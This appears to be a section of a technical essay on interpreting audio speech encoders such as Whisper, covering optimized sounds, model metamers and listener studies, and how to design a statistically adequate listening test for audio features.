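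### How much prior to use

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* writes the search as a sum of separate pulls:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + ε₁ ∇log p(y | xₙ) + ε₂ ∇log p(xₙ) + noise

The first gradient moves the input towards inputs that activate unit y more strongly than the other units in its layer, and the second moves it towards inputs that are common in real data. With ε₂ = 0, this is free optimization. As ε₂ grows, the output becomes more natural, until it is a random natural sound that has little to do with the unit.

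Suppose a unit responds equally to "sh" and to radio static. Unconstrained optimization would probably produce a hiss, which a listener might dismiss as adversarial noise. A generator trained on speech would produce a clean "sh", and the listener would conclude that the unit detects a phoneme. Neither sound alone shows that the unit responds to both. The "sh" is arguably more misleading, because listeners are less likely to question it.

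Other priors lie between these extremes. *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming* (2024) searches the settings of a virtual modular synthesizer for sounds that match a text prompt. The synthesizer makes brief, abstract sounds and has no learned model of speech, so if a search for sounds that activate an encoder's unit produced something like a vowel, the resemblance would come from the encoder. *VITAL* (Görgün et al., 2025) guides image optimization with statistics of the network's features on real images, and reports more understandable pictures than earlier methods produced. An audio version could require the optimized sound to produce activations in Whisper with the same statistics as real speech, which would need recordings but no generator.

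Even with a strong prior, optimized images can still reveal what a network has learned. In one test that the survey describes, researchers trained an image classifier on pictures with swapped colour channels, and the images they then optimized through a generator had swapped colours too. In another, they searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They confirmed that this was a real fault in the network by removing the bird from a real photograph, which the network still captioned as containing one.

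### Checks on an optimized sound

The simplest check is to play the generator's sound for the starting code before the optimized one. If the starting sound is already a woman saying a vowel, her voice and the vowel are not evidence of what the unit responds to, unless the search kept them because they increase the unit's activation.

Starting the search from several random codes shows which details are stable. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimized image suggested that one unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A set of images optimized to differ from each other showed that it responded mostly to fur texture, and a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated it. The same technique might show that one unit in Whisper Tiny responds to "sh", "ch" and "j". Pushing too hard for variety can add unrelated details. *Text2FX* runs each search three times and keeps the run with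 the lowest loss, which makes sense for choosing an audio effect, but someone interpreting a unit should listen to all the runs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because different starts often converge anyway and the generator may favour certain sounds.

We should also compare an optimized sound's activation with the activations of real clips. Bykov and colleagues standardize a unit's activations on a dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then split the data into blocks and take the highest activation from each. With 10,000 clips in 100 blocks, this gives 100 maxima. Suppose they range from 4 to 7. An optimized sound that reaches 6 activates the unit about as strongly as good natural examples do. If it reaches only 2, the search probably failed or the generator can't make the right sound. If it reaches 40, it relies on something that doesn't occur in the recordings.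 As with filtered recordings, we should measure the activation on the finished waveform.

The most direct way to measure the generator's contribution is a random-unit control. We could run the same search for 50 randomly chosen units and count how often an automatic phoneme recognizer finds an "m" in the results. If it finds one in nine out of ten runs for the supposed "m" unit but only one out of ten for random units, the "m" probably comes from the unit. If the generator tends to produce humming sounds and the random units score eight out of ten, we have learned very little. Random directions in the layer are a good second control. *Feature Visualization* found that they often seem interpretable too, though less often than individual units, so a recognizable sound isn't enough to show that a unit is special.

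An audio version of the colour test would not require training a new encoder. We could add a step before the encoder that raises every frequency in the sound by 25%, then repeat the search. If the unit depends on frequency, the new sound should have its energy at frequencies 20% lower than before, so that the added step brings it back to the frequencies the unit responds to. If the generator returns the same ordinary voice and the activation is lower, the generator is limiting what the search can show about the unit.

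## Tests of what people recognize

How recognizable a sound seems depends on what the listener already knows. The blogger who optimized sounds for wav2vec 2.0 knew that the network had learned from speech, and Reid and Sadov named Whisper's units by listening to the sounds themselves. Researchers who recruited listeners often ran small tests, such as the ten triplets per layer that Li and colleagues used to check for voices. Others revealed the answer, for example by showing raters the intended command before playing the optimized one. The most careful tests of synthesized sounds come from a group at MIT that studies human hearing.

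### Sounds with matching activations

In perception research, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but seem identical to a person. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. A model metamer is a synthetic input that gives nearly the same activations at one layer of a network as a real recording. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made model metamers for image and speech networks and tested whether people could recognize them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, repeated this with many more networks.

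To make a metamer of a recording, they ran the recording through the network and saved all the activations of one layer. They then started from faint white noise and adjusted its waveform by gradient steps to minimize

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of saved activations and A′ is the list for the synthetic sound. If A has length 10 and the difference between the lists has length 1, the loss is 0.1. The search ran for 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000. It used no smoothness penalty and no generative model, because these would have hidden how far the network's idea of a word is from a person's. It also needed no vocoder, since it worked on the waveform itself.

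Activation maximization raises one unit's activation as far as possible, often to values that no recording produces. A metamer must instead give every unit in the layer the value it has on a real recording, so the result can't be dismissed as a product of extreme activations.

The match between a metamer's activations and the original sound's is never exact, which was a weakness of the first study. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer pointed out that the correlation between the two was sometimes only 0.9. People might have failed to recognize the sounds because the search had stopped before finding a close enough match. In 2023, the researchers discarded any metamer whose match wasn't clearly better than the matches between a million random pairs of training examples. They also required the network to give the metamer the same label as the original. Correlations were typically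 close to 1, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognized.

### Listeners and 793 words

The 2023 study used two speech networks, a nine-stage convolutional network called CochCNN9 and a deeper one called CochResNet50. Both take as input a cochleagram, a picture of sound energy by time and frequency that imitates the inner ear's processing. Feather and colleagues trained them to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 words.

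The listeners did the same task. They heard a clip, typed the word in the middle, and could submit only words on the list. The researchers prepared 400 clips of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, each with a different middle word. Each participant heard each clip only once, either as natural speech or as a metamer from one layer, so nobody could recognize a metamer by remembering the original. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time (1 in 793).

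The study ran online, so the researchers screened participants. Of the 377 people who started, 224 passed a test for headphone use. Of those, 154 did well enough on a short practice set to go on to the main experiments. After the last exclusions, 120 remained, 20 in each of six experiments.

In an earlier laboratory version of the test, people identified 86% of the words in natural speech, and the online listeners did about as well. People could recognize metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original recordings. People's recognition fell sharply with depth in both networks, and metamers from the late layers sounded like noise. The networks still recognized these metamers as accurately as the originals. The difference between people and networks grew with depth (p < 0.0001).

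Listeners can cope with a lot of distortion, so the metamers must be very unlike speech. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, review experiments in which researchers cut speech into short pieces and reversed each one. People understood the speech perfectly when the pieces lasted 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly when they lasted more than 100. Speech recognizers got worse at similar lengths. A recognizer can therefore resemble a person on distortions that researchers chose and still differ greatly on sounds derived from its own activations.

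### What failure at deep layers means

Suppose a layer has one unit that adds up two spectrogram cells. A recording with the values 3 and 1 gives 4, and so does a noise with the values 0 and 4. No later layer can distinguish the two, because it receives only the 4. In the same way, a deep layer with thousands of units can give nearly the same activations to a spoken word and to a hiss that people don't recognize as that word.

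A speech recognizer should give the same word whoever says it, so discarding differences between speakers is useful. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained to recognize speech discard more of these differences in deeper layers. Whisper seems to discard them too. *VIPBench* (2026) compares encoders with the judgments of 806 people on whether two clips have the same voice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Whisper scored 0.65. Self-supervised encoders, the family that includes HuBERT and WavLM, scored 0.77 to 0.79, and supervised models such as Resemblyzer scored 0.85 to 0.87.

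A metamer in the wrong voice would still pass the word test as long as people recognized the word. The metamers from late layers failed because the networks also ignore differences that separate speech from noise.

This is consistent with the decoder experiments, in which deep layers of a recognizer gave distorted but partly intelligible speech. Many sounds produce the same deep activations as the original recording. A decoder trained on speech has learned to produce speech-like sounds, whereas a search that starts from noise finds a noisy sound with those activations. The layer contains enough information to identify the word among real recordings, but not enough to rule out sounds that nobody would say.

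The same applies to the features computed from that layer, because a sparse autoencoder receives only the layer's activations. If an "m" feature has the value 5 on a recording, it will have nearly the same value on an accurate metamer of that recording, even if the metamer is a hiss. The name "m" is still right for real speech, but it describes what activates the feature among the sounds in a dataset, and the feature may respond to many other sounds that no dataset contains. This makes it less surprising that Whisper transcribed Park's noise as a sentence about a red apple.

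A metamer is only one sample from the set, and the search may favour some kinds over others. *Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency Scattering* (2026), which makes metamers of music by matching a fixed mathematical transform instead of a trained network, notes that each new random start gives an independent metamer. Listening to several gives a better idea of what a layer ignores than listening to one.

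Passing the test proves little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer is the original recording. A representation can also fail the test even if people use it. There is good evidence that hearing uses averages of sound over time, yet Feather and colleagues found that matching such averages doesn't produce recognizable speech.

### Changing the network

Feather and colleagues then tried to make the metamers recognizable by changing the network, mainly through adversarial training. At each training step, a program finds a small change to the input that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. They changed the waveform for some networks and the cochleagram for others.

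Waveform training made metamers significantly more recognizable in four of five networks. Cochleagram training helped more in both designs. Adding random changes of the same size gave no such benefit, so the improvement didn't come merely from training on noisier input. Many metamers from the late layers were still unrecognizable.

Across 17 speech networks, those more robust to adversarial attacks tended to have more recognizable metamers (correlation 0.63), but the correlation came almost entirely from the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among the adversarially trained networks, there was no clear relationship. A speech encoder that resists attacks well could therefore still have metamers from its deep layers that sound like noise.

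Networks can also confuse sounds because they skip positions. If a layer keeps every second sample of a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz without first filtering out high frequencies, a 7,000 Hz tone gives the same samples as a 1,000 Hz tone, which is called aliasing. In the 2019 study, reducing aliasing made speech metamers more recognizable, except those from the deepest layers. Whisper's second convolution also skips every other time step, although its learned filter may remove some of the aliasing.

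Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty, like those used for optimized sounds, to the search for an image network's metamers. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did, and the activations matched less well. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first layer passed the matching criteria. Feather and colleagues didn't try such a penalty on the speech networks and said it isn't obvious what a suitable one for audio would be.

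### Matching several networks at once

Most of what makes a metamer unrecognizable seems to be particular to one network. When Feather and colleagues gave one network's late metamers to other networks, the others mostly failed to recognize them. Across 144 layers of speech networks, people recognized the same metamers that other networks recognized. Playing optimized sounds to a second recognizer is therefore a cheap way to screen them before paying listeners. Most of the sounds from the free search on spoken commands would have failed this screening, since a second classifier rarely recognized them.

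One of the 2019 reviewers suggested that if we could make a metamer for one person's brain, other people might not recognize it either, so perhaps no network should be expected to pass. Nobody can run that experiment. The reply in the 2023 study is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made metamers easier for other networks to recognize, so recognition doesn't have to involve quirks specific to one system. That makes the reviewer's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for people.

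If the quirks differ between networks, a search that has to satisfy several networks should avoid most of the quirks. In the two-cell example, suppose a second network subtracts the second cell from the first, so the recording gives 2. The noise (0, 4) matches the recording on the first network but gives −4 on the second. Only (3, 1) matches on both.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made image metamers that match several networks. Their program adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network, then switches to the next and keeps cycling. With four convolutional networks, the metamers stayed recognizable even when they matched layers 80% of the way through each network. A set of adversarially trained convolutional networks also worked and gave clearer images. Other classifiers named the metamers correctly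 48% of the time for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. Earlier work had usually got less than 20% for late layers, and guessing among the 16 categories gives about 6%.

The study's scores come from other classifiers, not from people. The classifiers varied widely, although Feather's results suggest that people would broadly agree with them. Vision transformers are a more serious problem for using the method in audio. Metamers that matched four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognize. Those that matched four adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other classifiers still often got them wrong. Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM are all transformers after their first few layers, so matching the three together might not produce recognizable speech. This would be easy to test because all three encoders are publicly available.

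### Predicting a unit's response

A person may hear a clear "sh" in an optimized sound and still be wrong about which recordings activate the unit, so recognizing the sound doesn't show that they understand the feature. Researchers on image networks test understanding by asking people to make predictions.

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly activate part of a network and measured how well they could predict its activations on new images. With synthetic images from Olah's method, people were right 82% of the time, where chance was 50%. With real photographs that strongly activated the same feature, which were meant only as a simple baseline, people were more accurate, faster and more confident. This held in most layers, for experts and beginners, and for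 features that the researchers chose by hand or at random. People who saw a single synthetic image were right 65% of the time, again less often than with a single photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. If synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation, as Olah and colleagues had argued, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, affects that activation. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time with no examples. Other kinds of examples helped about as much as the synthetic images.

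The 60% baseline matters when designing such a test because people can guess, without knowing anything about the unit, that covering the main object will change the activation more than covering a patch of sky. If the researchers had compared their results only with 50%, they would have credited the synthetic images with 18 points of improvement instead of 8.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run a prediction test like these on audio. The studies of Whisper's units by Reid and Sadov don't include one, nor do the studies that edited WavLM's activations. The closest is a test by Diwan and colleagues, in which workers judged whether clips matched a written label and were right 64.4% of the time for approved labels. But that measures the label as well as the feature, and it doesn't show whether filtered, resynthesized or optimized sounds would have helped.

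### A listening test for audio features

Such a test could compare all the methods directly. Take one feature of Whisper Small and prepare several sets of examples:

- its top-activating clips
- the same clips filtered down to the part that the feature uses
- pairs of resynthesized clips, with the feature unchanged and scaled up
- sounds optimized freely from noise
- sounds optimized through a speech generator

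Each listener hears one set, then pairs of new recordings, and says which recording in each pair activates the feature more. No listener should hear two sets for the same feature, since what they learned from the first would help with the second.

The new recordings in each pair should be similar in loudness, length and type of speaker. If one clip reaches an activation of 5 and the other stays at 0, but the first is also much louder, people will do well by choosing the louder clip. The new recordings should also come from a different dataset than the top-activating clips. Otherwise the top-activating clips have an unfair advantage, because both sets share the dataset's accidental pairings of sounds, such as wind with trains. The researchers should pick features at random, not from a list of those that already have good names.

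Two controls would help interpret scores on this test, where guessing gives 50%. In the first, listeners hear the examples for a different feature and then judge the same pairs. If they still get 58% right, the pairs themselves account for 8 points above chance. The second replaces the features with random directions in the layer and makes examples in the same way. If people predict those just as well, the method may be fine, but the feature is no easier to understand than an arbitrary direction.

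How many trials would it take to tell a method that gives 60% from guessing? If we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. With a round 200 trials, someone who guesses gets 100 right on average and gets 115 or more right only about 2% of the time. Someone who can answer correctly 60% of the time gets 115 or more right about 79% of the time. Twenty trials would be far too few, because someone who guesses gets 12 or more right a quarter of the time.

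That calculation treats the 50% as known. Zimmermann's result suggests that the baseline should be measured, and the controls also vary randomly. Telling 60% from a measured 50% takes about 390 trials in each group. Telling apart two methods, one at 60% and the other at 70%, takes about 360 trials for each. Trials from one person also give less information than the same number from different people, because some listeners are better than others. If one listener's answers have a correlation of even 0.05 with each other, 20 trials from that person give only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

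Listening time is manageable. A set of ten trials needs about a minute of audio, with 20 seconds for ten two-second examples and 40 seconds for ten pairs of two-second clips. At 390 trials for each of five methods and one control group, the test needs 2,340 trials, or about four hours of audio shared among all the listeners. Spreading the trials over a few hundred features would show how the methods do on average, but to learn about one particular feature, all the trials would have to be about that feature.

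Recruitment would take longer. About a third of the people who started Feather's online experiments were included in the results, so getting 60 usable listeners would require nearly 190 people to start.

Listeners could also do a sound version of Zimmermann's task. After hearing the examples, they would play one new recording and say which of two short stretches would lower the feature's activation more if silenced. For the feature that tracks whether the previous sound was nasal, the right answer in "net" would be the "n", even though the activation peaks on the vowel.
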